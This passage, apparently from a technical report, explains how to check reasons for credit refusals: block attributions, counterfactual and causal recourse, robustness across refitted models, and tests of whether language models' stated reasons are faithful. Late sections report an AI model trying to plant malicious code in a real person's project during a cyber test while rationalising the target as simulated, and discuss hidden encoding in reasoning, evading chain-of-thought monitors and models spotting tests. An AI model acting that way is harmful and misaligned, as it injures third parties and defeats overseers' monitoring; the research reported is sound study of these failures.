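A lender that has to state its reasons for a refusal can rank the inputs that counted against the applicant and name the top few. To calculate the ranking, *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) first groups related inputs into blocks. A card's balance, limit and utilization (the share of the limit in use) form one block, because changing one alone would describe an impossible account. The reference cases are applicants whose estimated risk was just low enough to pass. For each reference, the software replaces the blocks one at a time with the refused applicant's, in every possible order, and averages each block's effect, as in the Shapley formula. Six blocks require only 64 model evaluations per reference, so the averages can be computed exactly. The block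 with the largest average effect is the leading candidate for the refusal letter.

Sudjianto and Burakov tested the method on simulated credit files, explaining 400 refusals in each of five runs. They compared each refused applicant first with 50 random applicants who had narrowly passed, and then with the 50 whom the model treated as most similar to the refused applicant. Switching the comparison group changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. The model's errors had less effect, since replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula, which the researchers had written, changed the leading reason for only about 7%.

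One applicant had an account at least 90 days past due and was using 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. The random references also used 53% of their limits on average, but only about half had any account 30 or more days past due. Late payments therefore contributed 1.87 to a total risk gap of 1.76 (on the model's log-odds scale), while credit use contributed −0.07. Other blocks partly offset the late payments. The similar references all had late payments but used only 27% of their limits, so credit use contributed 1.14 and late payments 0.61 when the applicant was compared with them. The researchers picked this case because the change was unusually large. Both facts raised the applicant's risk under the true formula, so neither letter would have been false.

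In the US, Regulation B governs refusal notices. According to Sudjianto and Burakov, its official commentary describes two possible methods, which compare the applicant either with those at or just above the passing score or with all applicants. So Mara's lender could have grounds for naming either debt or the missed payment. It should choose its reference group before it sees any refusals, as with the tolerance for a set of refits, and store that choice in the decision record.

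Blocks seem to make the reasons more stable. When Sudjianto and Burakov trained models with two other tree-based programs and kept the reference cases the same, the leading reason matched the original model's for 94% to 97% of applicants. This is a weaker test than agreement among all 25 refits, which Caraker and colleagues required. Still, a swap between salary and bonus can't change the leading reason if both belong to an "income" block. Blocks also make the reasons vaguer. A block for card debt doesn't show whether the problem was a high balance or a low limit, so someone has to determine that before writing the applicant's letter.

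### Models that people can read directly

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that lenders, courts and hospitals should stop explaining opaque models after the fact and use readable models instead. Such explanations can be "misleading and often wrong", a phrase quoted by Günther and colleagues. An explanation that matched a complex model in every case would be equivalent to the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases.

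The traditional readable model in lending is the scorecard, which puts each fact about an applicant into a band and adds up the points for those bands. Because the scorecard lists the points for every band, its attributions need no sampling, and any dip in the score between two incomes would be visible. Mara could check how a smaller debt or a clean payment record would have changed her score.

A standard scorecard gives up some flexibility. As Sudjianto and Burakov point out, it assigns the same points for using 85% of a credit limit in a spotless fifteen-year file as in a two-year file full of late payments, whereas a tree-based model can treat the two differently. Across Thackshanaramana's 24 datasets, logistic regression was right 79.2% of the time and XGBoost 82.7%, both at default settings. A lender may or may not accept that loss of accuracy, and its size will differ from one dataset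 to another.

Using a scorecard also still requires choosing a reference case. Both of Mara's rankings came from the same formula, which anyone can read. Refitting can change the reasons even when the new model is as readable as the original, as model B is. Some methods for keeping formulas short make this worse. Caraker and colleagues note that Lasso, which simplifies a formula by setting some weights to zero, tends to keep one of several correlated inputs and drop the others, so the main reason in one version may be missing from the next.

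## Finding the changes that would have reversed the decision

Mara can work out from a readable formula where six more points could come from. If the model is complex, a program has to search for a counterfactual explanation, which states a change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed the standard form of this search in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). In their example, a lender refuses someone with an income of £30,000 and adds that £45,000 would have been enough.

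### The search and its measure of distance

The search looks for an altered set of inputs, x′, that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's actual inputs, f(x′) is the score the model gives the altered inputs, and y′ is the score the applicant needs to reach. For Mara, x is 32, 40 and 1, and y′ is 30. The squared term penalizes altered inputs whose score misses the target, and d(x, x′) penalizes those that are far from the actual inputs. The number λ sets how much a miss counts. The program solves the problem for one value of λ, then keeps raising λ and solving again until the score is close enough to the target. The software that trains a neural network can also do this search, by holding the model's weights fixed and adjusting the inputs instead.

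For Mara, removing the missed payment, lowering the debt ratio to 30 or raising her income to 44 would each be enough to reverse the decision. The model contains no information about which is easiest for her. That ranking comes from d, which someone has to choose.

In raw units, the missed payment is a change of 1, the debt ratio a change of 10 and the income a change of 12, but these numbers depend on how the lender records each input. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies between people, and adding up the results. If that deviation is 12 for income and 8 for the debt ratio, the raise becomes a change of 1 and the debt reduction a change of 1.25. In a group of applicants where the deviations are 8 for income and 10 for the debt ratio, the raise becomes 1.5 and the debt reduction 1, so the advice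 switches from the raise to the debt reduction although Mara and the model haven't changed. If most applicants have no missed payments, the deviation for that input is zero and the division fails. The deviations measure how much applicants vary, not whether Mara could more easily earn another 12,000 a year or cut her yearly repayments from 12,800 to 9,600.

The choice of distance can greatly affect which changes the search finds. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, LSAT entrance test score and race. They then searched for changes that would give each of five students an average prediction. For a student with a grade average of 3.7 and an LSAT score of 48, the search using plain squared distance changed the grade average to −1.6 and the LSAT score to 45.9. With the recommended distance, the grade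 average stayed the same and the LSAT score changed to 32.4.

The program also produced fractional values for race until the researchers restricted it to the two values in the data. Plain squared distance causes the same problem for Mara, because the change it produces cuts her missed payments from 1 to about 0.26.

When race was restricted to valid values, the counterfactuals for both Black students changed their race to white, which was evidence that the predictions depended on race. The counterfactuals for the white students left race unchanged, although the model was the same, so a counterfactual that leaves an input unchanged is not evidence that the input was irrelevant.

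Nobody else knows how hard each change would be for Mara, so it makes sense to give her several options. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan, 2026) models the whole range of feasible alternatives as a probability distribution, from which a lender could draw as many different suggestions as it likes.

### From a changed input to an action

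"With a debt ratio of 30, you would have got the loan" sounds like a promise, but it makes only the first of these claims:

- Replacing 40 with 30 in the input makes this system approve Mara.
- Mara can do something that lowers her ratio to 30 and doesn't make her other inputs worse.
- If she does it and applies again, the lender will approve her.

The lender can run the system on the changed input to check whether the decision reverses, as long as the test includes the rules that apply after the score.

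Advice on reversing a refusal is most likely to fail when a case has several independent problems. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested whether acting on language models' explanations of refused requests, including applications for American food, student and housing aid, would reverse the refusals. When asked to list every reason, small open models gave advice that worked in 90% of cases with two independent reasons for refusal, but in 43% of cases with four or more. One larger model's success rate was 97% with the policy text and 58% without it.

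Whether an action would produce the desired input depends on cause and effect. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) describes an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and $25,000 in the bank. The lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their balance reaches $225,000. A counterfactual search suggests a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, which is enough for approval (85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000). The search suggested a raise two and a half times as large as necessary because it did not account for the effect of salary on savings.

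The same applies to Mara's case. Her debt ratio is her repayments divided by her income, so it falls when she earns more. The counterfactual income of 44,000, which is 12,000 more than she earns now, assumes that the ratio stays at 40. That would happen only if her yearly repayments rose to 17,600. If they stay at 12,800, she needs a raise of only about 5,250, to about 37,250, which lowers the ratio to 34.4 and brings her score to 30.

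The advice can also fail because of side effects. Suppose Mara sells her car to pay off the car loan. Her yearly repayments fall to 9,600, but she can no longer reach her second job, so her income falls to 28,000. Her ratio is then 34.3 instead of 30, and her score is 25.4.

Karimi and colleagues therefore search over actions instead of inputs. Their method sets the inputs a person acts on to their new values, uses a causal model to calculate how the other inputs respond, and looks for the action that gets the person approved with the least effort. They prove that changing only the inputs named in a counterfactual is not guaranteed to work in general unless those inputs affect no others. For 50 people in the German credit data, the actions recommended by the older approach took 39% more effort on average with a logistic regression and 65% more with a decision tree. Under the older approach,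 one 32-year-old man would have had to wait six years to get his loan, while the causal method recommended that he apply the following year and borrow $800 less.

These comparisons assume that the causal model is right. The arithmetic link between Mara's income and her ratio is certain, but whether people who get a raise also borrow more has to be estimated. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) therefore treats the causal model as unknown. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left causal models out because they considered them hard to build and explain, and unnecessary for people who use a counterfactual to check their data for errors.

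People also can't act on every input. Karimi and colleagues distinguish inputs that never change, such as race, from those that change only as a consequence of something else, such as a credit score. *Leaf Values as Coordinates* (2026) measured how often recommendations still worked after it removed every change a person could not make, such as becoming younger. Two established methods, NICE and FACE, kept 41% and 44% of their original success rates. The paper's own method kept 58% because it recommends changes to more inputs, so some usable changes remain after the impossible ones are removed. Short recommendations are easier to follow, but a list of two changes may be useless if one is impossible.

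### Applying again

By the time Mara pays down her debts, the lender may have refitted its model. Suppose it now uses model C, the equally accurate refit that gives more weight to debt and less to income and missed payments.

| Change to Mara's inputs | Original model | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 23.6 |
| No missed payment | 32 | 27.6 |
| Debt ratio of 30 | 30 | 30.6 |
| Income of 44, same debt ratio | 30 | 27.2 |

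Of the original changes, only the debt reduction still reverses the decision. Removing the missed payment, which had the most points to spare under the original model, now leaves her 2.4 points short. The raise to 37,250 with unchanged repayments also fails narrowly, with a score of 29.1. A raise to 44,000 would succeed with a score of 34.8, because her debt ratio would fall to 29.1.

Advice can also stop working when the model stays the same, because applicants' circumstances change while they are acting on it. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, tested this by adding trends and seasonal swings to three datasets, including one on loans. On the loan data, 92% of recommendations from a method that ignores causal links succeeded when issued, but only 13% succeeded fifty time steps later. A larger safety margin raised the later figure only to 17%.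 They also prove that, for any fixed margin, some trend will eventually overcome it.

Their own method forecasts how people's inputs will change and looks for actions that work across the forecast range. At the later date, 72% of its recommendations were valid, against 39% for the best method that ignored time, but its results varied greatly between runs. It had no advantage on income data, because 97% of one older method's recommendations were still valid. The trends were artificial because banks rarely release records of people who reapply, so the study doesn't show how quickly real loan advice expires. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon and Radanović, 2025) designs recommendations to last for a set period, which would at least let a lender tell applicants when its advice expires.

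Advice can stop working if many people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company whose model favours job applicants who have a master's degree in software engineering or are very active on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A degree makes someone a better engineer, whereas GitHub activity is mostly a sign that they already are one. If rejected applicants use tools that post code automatically every day, the activity stops predicting skill, and the next version of the model may give it no weight. Similarly, if many borrowers lowered their debt ratios by moving loans into a relative's name, a low ratio would become a weaker sign that someone will repay.

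König and colleagues found that ordinary counterfactuals and the causal actions requiring the least effort often fail in this way, because both may target such signs. Advice remained valid much more reliably when limited to actions that make the person better qualified. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) similarly warns that advice aimed only at the prediction can create "moving goalposts". For insurance pricing, *From Explaining to Enabling* (2026) formally requires that recommendations lead to the desired actual outcome with high probability, and shows that achieving the target prediction doesn't guarantee this.

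The cut-off can move too. Mara's lender approves anyone who scores 30, but a lender with a fixed amount to lend might approve the top 40% of applicants. If refused applicants all raise their scores to the old cut-off, more people will qualify than there are loans, so the cut-off will rise. Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, simulated this with four real datasets and two artificial ones. Advice aimed at the old cut-off took effort to follow and barely improved people's chances compared with doing nothing.

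Higher targets led to more acceptances but required more effort. On Californian income data, Jabbari raised the limit on each person's effort from 0.25 to 1.5, where 1 is a change of one standard deviation in a single input. The share of initially refused people who were later accepted rose from 9.6% to 51.4%, while the average effort rose from 0.05 to 1.11. A simpler policy that set everyone the same target achieved about the same acceptance rate with an average effort of 0.61. Since the number of places was fixed, each person who gained a place displaced another applicant.

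### Advice that works under several models

Robust recourse looks for an action that succeeds even if the model or the data turn out to be somewhat different. When the uncertainty is about which of several equally good models the lender will use, the problem is

min over x′, max over h in H: ℓ(h(x′)), subject to c(x, x′) ≤ δ

H is the set of models, and ℓ is a penalty that shrinks as the score from model h rises. The function c(x, x′) measures the effort of changing x to x′, and δ is the most effort the person can make. In effect, the search raises the lowest score from any model in H while keeping the effort within δ.

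If Mara lowered her debt ratio to 30, she would score 30 under the original model, 35.4 under model B and 30.6 under model C, which is enough for approval under all three. If she could lower it by only five points, she would still be refused under the original model and model C, and would have to combine that with another change. Without the missed payment, a ratio of 36.5 would be enough under all three models.

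Checking three formulas by hand is easy, but a lender may have dozens of complex models. *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) presents ORPM, an algorithm that treats the search as a game. It starts by giving every model equal weight and finds the feasible action that does best against the weighted group. It then gives more weight to the models on which that action did worst and searches again, usually for 200 rounds. When the penalties are convex (bowl-shaped, with no false low points), the average of all the actions found gets close to the best possible answer. For other models, including most neural networks, this guarantee may not hold.

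In most tests on five real datasets and an artificial one, ORPM found advice that satisfied all the models more often than earlier methods did. The table gives results for the German credit data at a budget of 2, which is enough to change one input by two standard deviations. The test cases were people refused by at least half of the models.

| Share of people for whom... | 24 linear models | 12 decision trees |
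|---|---|---|
| an affordable action satisfies one model, on average | 92.5% | 99.5% |
| every model has an affordable action, possibly a different one | 64.4% | 94.5% |
| one affordable action satisfies every model | 57.2% | 53.4% |
| ORPM finds such an action | 57.1% | 53.4% |

ORPM found robust advice for almost everyone who had any available, but more than four in ten people had none within the original budget. With the decision trees, the main obstacle was that different trees required different actions. Raising the budget to 5 let ORPM succeed for 99.7% of people with the linear models and 98.4% with the trees, so most of the others could get robust advice if they could make much larger changes. When a lender has no robust advice for someone, it must either say that it has nothing reliable to suggest or give advice that works for the current model and say that it may not last.

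In a dataset of 150,000 borrowers, people under 40 were less likely than older people to have an action available within a given budget. At a budget of 1, the gap averaged 6.7 percentage points when the action had to satisfy a single decision tree, and was 29.5 points when it had to satisfy all 12.

Recommendations that work for a chosen set of models may also fail for others. On the COMPAS data, 59.5% of ORPM's recommendations worked for all 24 linear models in the set, but only 30.5% worked for all of another 50 similar models. On the borrower data, the figure fell from 100% to zero, while a rival method that guards against a continuous range of models still reached 99%. The lender faces this risk because its next refit will almost certainly not be in the set it used to prepare the advice.

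Errors in the applicant's data cause a similar problem. Suppose Mara's true debt ratio is 45, but the lender had no figure and its software filled in 40. The advice to cut the ratio by ten points works on the lender's record, but it leaves her true ratio at 35 and her score at 27. Leofante, Neider and Yalçıner (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs*, measured how often this happens. They deleted values from four datasets on wine, diabetes, concrete and a power plant, filled the gaps in three standard ways, and applied each explanation method's advice to the true data.

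Nine of the ten methods produced changes that always worked on the filled-in data. When one value was missing, median validity on the true data was 0.856 for robust methods and 0.713 for the others. With three values missing, the medians fell to 0.703 and 0.589. Robust methods did better even though most were designed for changes in the model, not gaps in the data. Their advice still often failed, and they all required larger changes than a method that only minimizes the size of the change. A lender that marks filled-in values in its decision record can avoid part of this problem by asking Mara for the missing figure before it advises her.

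The lender could also take on some of the risk itself. If it promised to use the original model and cut-off for Mara's next application within a year, she would have to satisfy one known formula instead of every model the lender might adopt. A debt ratio of 30 would then be enough, as long as her income and payment record didn't get worse. But the lender would have to keep an old model in service and make some loans that its newer model would refuse.

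## Checking a language model's stated reasons

The searches and attributions described so far work on a row of numbers. If the lender instead gives a language model Mara's whole file, including her covering letter, the refusal comes with a page of stated reasons. Finding out whether those reasons are faithful requires an experiment.

### Changing one detail

The basic experiment is to change one detail that shouldn't matter and keep the rest of the file the same. Mara's letter might mention that she sings in a church choir. An investigator deletes that sentence, runs both versions of the file through the model, compares the decisions and checks whether the stated reasons mention the choir. If the sentence affects the decision but the reasons don't mention it, the reasons leave out something Mara would want to know.

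One run of each version isn't enough, because a language model can reach different verdicts on identical files. Suppose the model approves Mara in 30 of 100 runs with the sentence and in 55 of 100 without it. The difference is 25 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12 to 38, so the sentence very probably matters. Pairing up the runs and counting how often the verdicts differ would be less informative. If a model approves a file half the time, a second run will disagree with the first half the time, whether it uses the same file or an altered version that is always approved.

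Tests of a whole system usually use many different files and run each version once, so the tester can only count flips. Suppose the decision flips in 10 of 100 pairs where one file is altered, and in 8 of 100 pairs where the same file is run twice unaltered. The difference of 2 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from about −6 to +10, so the altered detail may have had no effect. The tester would need about 3,200 pairs of each kind to have an 80% chance of telling a flip rate of 10% from one of 8%.

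The direction of the flips can be more informative than their number. Random variation should turn refusals into approvals about as often as the reverse. If 9 of the 10 flips went the same way, that would be fairly good evidence of an effect, because chance alone produces a split at least this uneven only about 2% of the time.

### Names, credentials and framing

In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) ran a test of this kind on 11 language models. They wrote short invented cases in ten fields, including lending, hiring and criminal justice, and altered one of three kinds of detail. Demographic changes replaced a name such as James Smith with Jamal Washington. Authority changes replaced a prestigious source with a less prestigious one, such as a Harvard study with a community college study. Framing changes restated the same fact, so that "95% of patients survived" became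 "5% of patients died". The table gives flip rates pooled over all 11 models. Each figure for a single field is based on about 110 pairs.

| Detail altered | Mean of ten fields | Lending | Hiring | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | 2.2% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 4.7% |
| Authority | 5.8% | 3.6% | 10.9% | 22.6% |
| Framing | 5.0% | 3.7% | 4.5% | 20.4% |

To measure ordinary variation, Basu and Chakraborty ran 300 control pairs that differed only in punctuation or a synonym, and the model's answer flipped in about 5% of them. The flip rates for demographic changes are below 5% in all ten fields. The mean rates for authority and framing are close to 5%, but would fall to 3.9% and 3.3% without finance. The clearest result is that investment recommendations were easy to sway. Hiring decisions also showed some sensitivity to credentials.

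A single noise level for all 11 models is also too crude. Three of them flipped on only 1.1% to 1.3% of altered pairs, so their ordinary variation is presumably well below 5%. For those models, a flip rate of 4% could be a real effect. A lender should measure the variation of its own model on its own files.

A flipped recommendation is a fault only if the detail that changed was irrelevant. In one finance example, the company's figures stay the same, but the "strong buy" rating comes from JP Morgan's top analyst in one version and a retail investor's blog in the other. A careful investor might reasonably give the analyst's rating more weight. The framing result is harder to excuse, because describing the same fact as a loss or a gain should not change the recommendation.

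Invented cases may understate the problem. Basu and Chakraborty also built 300 cases from real COMPAS records, and GPT-5.2 changed its decision on 10.0% of them, compared with 3.7% of the invented cases across all fields. This result covers one model in one field, with only 50 pairs testing authority and 50 testing framing.

They then tried to reduce the flips by having the model fill in a structured assessment and letting a fixed rule make the final decision. For lending, the form asks whether credit is good, fair or poor, whether employment is stable, and whether the debt-to-income ratio is low, medium or high. Good credit earns two points, stable employment and a low ratio earn one each, and approval requires at least two points. If Mara has a stable job and a ratio that isn't low, the decision depends on how the model rates her credit in light of her one missed payment. With "good" credit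 she has three points and gets the loan, but with "fair" credit she has one point and doesn't.

Flip rates fell for seven of the nine models tested this way, and the median reduction was 49%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell from 5.3% to 0.2%. Claude Opus 4.6's stayed at 1.3%, and GPT-5.2's rose from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because it filled in the form inconsistently. The form also worked poorly in education, where changes in framing flipped none of the free-form decisions but 16.3% of the structured ones. Still, an investigator can see which entry in a form changed, which is easier than checking a page of prose.

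Earlier tests on résumés found higher rates of changed decisions. In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) had eight models accept or reject job applicants, changing only cues to gender and ethnicity. Claude 4 changed its decision in 9.1% of cases, GPT-4.1 in 10.7%, DeepSeek-V3 in 17.5% and the smallest model, LLaMA 1B, in 37.0%. These rates include any flips that would have happened on an unchanged résumé, so LLaMA 1B may be erratic in general and not especially sensitive to identity. Basu and Chakraborty's lower rate of 2.7% in hiring is not clear evidence of progress, for the same reason and because the two tests used different models, materials and ways of presenting identity.

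### Reasons that omit what changed the verdict

When a decision flips, the model's stated reasons usually change too. Basu and Chakraborty used a language model to compare the reasons given for the two verdicts in each of 140 flips. The reasons differed in substance in 80% of cases and were equivalent in the other 20%, even though the verdicts were opposite. Basu and Chakraborty call the larger group "reasoned" flips, but new reasons don't show that reasoning produced the new verdict. The altered detail may have changed the verdict first, and the model may then have produced reasons to fit it.

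Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues found what looks like this pattern in loan decisions (*Biases in the Blind Spot*, 2026). They gave seven models from 2025 or earlier a set of 2,500 synthetic loan applications and varied details such as the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Only 12.4% of its responses in cases where the decision flipped cited religion as a factor. In one pair with identical finances, the model refused one version of the applicant, calling the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern, and approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed the same ratio.

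Their method flags a detail only when two conditions hold. The flips must lean in one direction by more than chance would explain, after correcting for the number of details tested, and the model must cite the detail as a reason in no more than 30% of the flipped cases. Repeating the detail in a summary of the file doesn't count as citing it, but dismissing it as "not a factor" does.

Another language model reads 30 of the applications and proposes details to test, so a person doesn't have to guess them in advance. This is how the researchers came to test Spanish fluency and formality of writing as well as race and gender. In the hiring test, all the effects of gender and race that the model's stated reasons left out favoured women or applicants presented as Black, by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points. About a third of all the effects the researchers detected have a 95% confidence interval that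 includes zero, so some of the individual findings may be due to chance.

An average shift of 3.7 points is also weak evidence about any one applicant. Most applications got the same decision with and without the sentence about religion, and each version ran only once, so some of the changed decisions were ordinary variation between runs. The result would be a good reason for Mara's investigator to test religion in her file, running each version a hundred times, but it couldn't show that religion had affected her refusal.

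### Tests with planted hints

Loan files have no answer key, so it can be hard to prove that a detail misled the model. Researchers often use questions with known answers instead, and plant a hint that points to a wrong answer. If a model answers correctly without the hint but switches to the hinted answer with it, the hint almost certainly influenced the answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it. Turpin and colleagues used planted cues in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran hint experiments on reasoning models, which produce working text, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

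The hints can look like official information. In an example from *CRoS* (2026), a block of data attached to the question lists a wrong answer and labels it as peer-reviewed. Models given such hints often produced a plausible derivation of the wrong answer without mentioning the source. *CRoS* proposes a training method meant to make models acknowledge hints more often. In its examples, the retrained model names the hint but still gives the wrong answer, so a model can state its reasons faithfully and still make a bad decision.

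*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) measures how often reasoning models with publicly released parameters mention a hint that influenced their answer. It covers 10,506 such cases and checks both the chain of thought and the final answer.

| Where the model referred to the hint | Share of influenced cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought and final answer | 32.4% |
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
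| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

An applicant who sees only the final answer would learn of the influence in about a third of these cases, while an investigator who also has the chain of thought would find some reference to it in 88%. A lender that uses a reasoning model should therefore keep the chain of thought in its decision record, if the vendor supplies it. Developers are often reluctant to share it, partly because competitors could use it to train their own models.

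Even the 88% is generous, because the count relied on keywords, and a keyword can appear in a sentence that rejects the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) applies a stricter rule. Its graders count a chain of thought as faithful only if the model used the hint as a reason for its answer, not if it mentioned the hint just to question or dismiss it. Suppose Mara's refusal included the sentence "the applicant's religion is not a factor", even though deleting the mention of the choir changed the verdict. Arcuschin and colleagues would count religion as mentioned, while *Lie to Me* would count the reasoning as unfaithful, so rates from studies with different rules are not comparable.

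### Other ways for reasoning to mislead

Hint tests catch only one kind of failure. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three kinds, each with its own test.

- **Rationalization:** the model has already settled on an answer and writes reasons to suit it. Planted hints test for this.
- **Scaffolding:** writing the text gives the model room for further computation, but the words don't describe that computation. Testers edit the chain of thought and see whether the answer responds. If the working says "one missed payment" and changing it to "none" never affects the verdict, the sentence was probably not doing what it appears to do.
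- **Hidden encoding:** the choice or order of words carries information that a reader can't see. Testers reword the text while keeping its meaning. If the model then does worse, the exact wording mattered.

Passing one of these tests doesn't rule out the other failures, so Davies and Bearman want developers to publish results for all three. They reviewed disclosures up to mid-October 2026 and found that none of the three leading US developers does so. Anthropic still finds some unfaithful reasoning when it audits its models, though less in the more powerful ones. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, had a "substantial decrease" in how well an observer can monitor it through its chain of thought. The model can also reshape that text on request much better than earlier models could. This makes a clean-looking chain of thought weaker evidence than before, although the ability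 to reshape the text is not evidence that the model does so in ordinary use.

### Why the reasons can still be useful

The main argument for reading a chain of thought is that some tasks are too hard for a model to do without one. If a model can correctly work out a benefit claim from a dozen dates and linked rules only when it writes out the steps, those steps must contain much of what produced the answer. An investigator can check them for a wrong date. Emmons and colleagues made this argument in 2025 and found that models struggled to evade a monitor when the task required a chain of thought.

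Arcuschin and colleagues accept the argument but point out that a chain of thought can be necessary and still omit something that influenced the result. The steps of the benefit calculation might all be genuine even if the claimant's name affected how the model read an ambiguous rule.

The argument is also weakest for simple decisions. A model could probably weigh an income, a debt ratio and a missed payment, and refuse Mara, without writing out its reasoning. An investigator can test this by running her file with the reasoning switched off. If the verdicts are the same, the model didn't need the text, so necessity is no reason to trust it. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra can do many more tasks without a chain of thought than its predecessors could, so the range of such tasks is growing.

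A different defence is that reasons don't have to be complete to be informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation of one case helps an observer predict its decision on a similar case. They took pairs of real records, such as two patients who differ in one or two facts, and had 18 models decide both. Five other models then predicted the second decision, with and without the explanation of the first. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

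gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 9 of the 30 percentage points they had been getting wrong, or 30%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations written by a different model that had made the same decision helped less, even when that model was stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations of its own decisions draw on some information that other models don't have.

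But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the second case wrong. In one scenario, a car would kill four men unless it swerved into four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and gave the principle of "not taking active measures". When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve.

Mayne and colleagues found little sign that models were covering up social bias. When models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common when the two people being compared differed in education, but no more common when they differed in race, sex or age. This is compatible with the loan results, because effects of three to five percentage points would be hard to see among a thousand pairs per dataset. Stated reasons seem to be a fair guide to how a model treats the main facts of a case, but a poor guide to small influences that shouldn't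 affect its decision.

### Replaying a real case of misconduct

The strongest test of a stated reason is to remove the facts behind it and see whether the decision changes. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, did this after an incident in July 2026. During a test of hacking skills, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project run by someone unconnected to the test. In its reasoning, the model had described this person as a simulated character in the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of 43 test runs.

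If that belief caused the attack, correcting it should have prevented the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restarted the task from just before the key step, with a simulator in place of the internet. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information showing that the person was real and outside the test. They then either let the model carry on or asked it directly about the situation.

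As the evidence grew, the model's answers changed but its conduct didn't. After about four edits, it answered more often than not that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. Yet with all 16 edits in place, it still attacked in every run observed. An explicit instruction not to attack worked much better, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

So the claim that the person was simulated probably didn't drive the decision. The model had probably taken in the new facts, because its answers to direct questions reflected them. Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model interprets the evidence in a way that favours the conclusion that lets the task continue. For example, it inferred that the person must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but many human programmers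 also keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the person was simulated.

Other models behaved similarly. Six of the seven in this comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked separately, they judged that attacking would cause real harm. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained explicit thoughts about harm, so a monitor searching for such thoughts would have missed many attacks. The gap between the models' answers and their actions depended partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

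These were all cybersecurity tasks, so the rates don't carry over to lending. The method still applies, as does a warning about questioning a model after the fact. If Mara's lender asked its model whether a choir should affect a loan, the model would surely answer no. But answering that question is a different task from assessing her application, so the answer isn't evidence of how the model handled her file.

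Test files should also look like ordinary ones. Newer Anthropic models attacked far less in a larger set of simulated tests, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing whether they behave as intended. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement would remain without that suspicion. A lender that tests its model on obviously artificial applicants could face the same uncertainty.

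### Systems that give no reasons

A decision model returns only probabilities, so it produces no text to check for faithfulness. Comparing altered files still works because it needs only the decisions, and the probabilities make the comparison more sensitive. If deleting the choir from Mara's file raises her probability of approval from 0.31 to 0.45, the investigator can see an effect even though both versions end in refusal. The shift has to be larger than the variation between identical requests, which reached 0.07 for Jev in Subramanian's tests.

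When a system gives only a number, such as 0.31, the investigator has no stated reasons to suggest what to test. If it had written a page that dwelt on Mara's covering letter, the investigator could start by testing the letter. Without such leads, someone has to list the details to test, perhaps with the help of a language model, as Arcuschin and colleagues did. An influence that nobody thinks of will go unnoticed unless evidence from inside the network points to it.

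A lender could have a language model write the refusal letter from the file and the verdict. The letter would read well, but the model that wrote it would have had no part in the decision. In the tests by Mayne and colleagues, a model's own explanations were more helpful for predicting its decisions than explanations from an outside model. The lender would do better to test the reasons before sending them. If the letter gives the missed payment as the reason, removing that payment from the file should raise the probability of approval by more than the probability varies between identical requests.

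## Looking at the computation inside the network

Evidence from inside the network might point to an influence that nobody thought to test. It might also show how a fact in the file led to the decision.

When a language model reads Mara's file, each layer of the network produces lists of numbers called activations. These depend on her file, while the network's parameters are the same for every applicant. An internal explanation of her refusal would identify features, which are patterns in the activations that stand for something a person can name, such as "missed payment". It would also trace the links between features, perhaps from "missed payment" to "credit risk" to "say refuse". Researchers would need to test these links through interventions, changing a feature and checking whether the verdict changes as expected.

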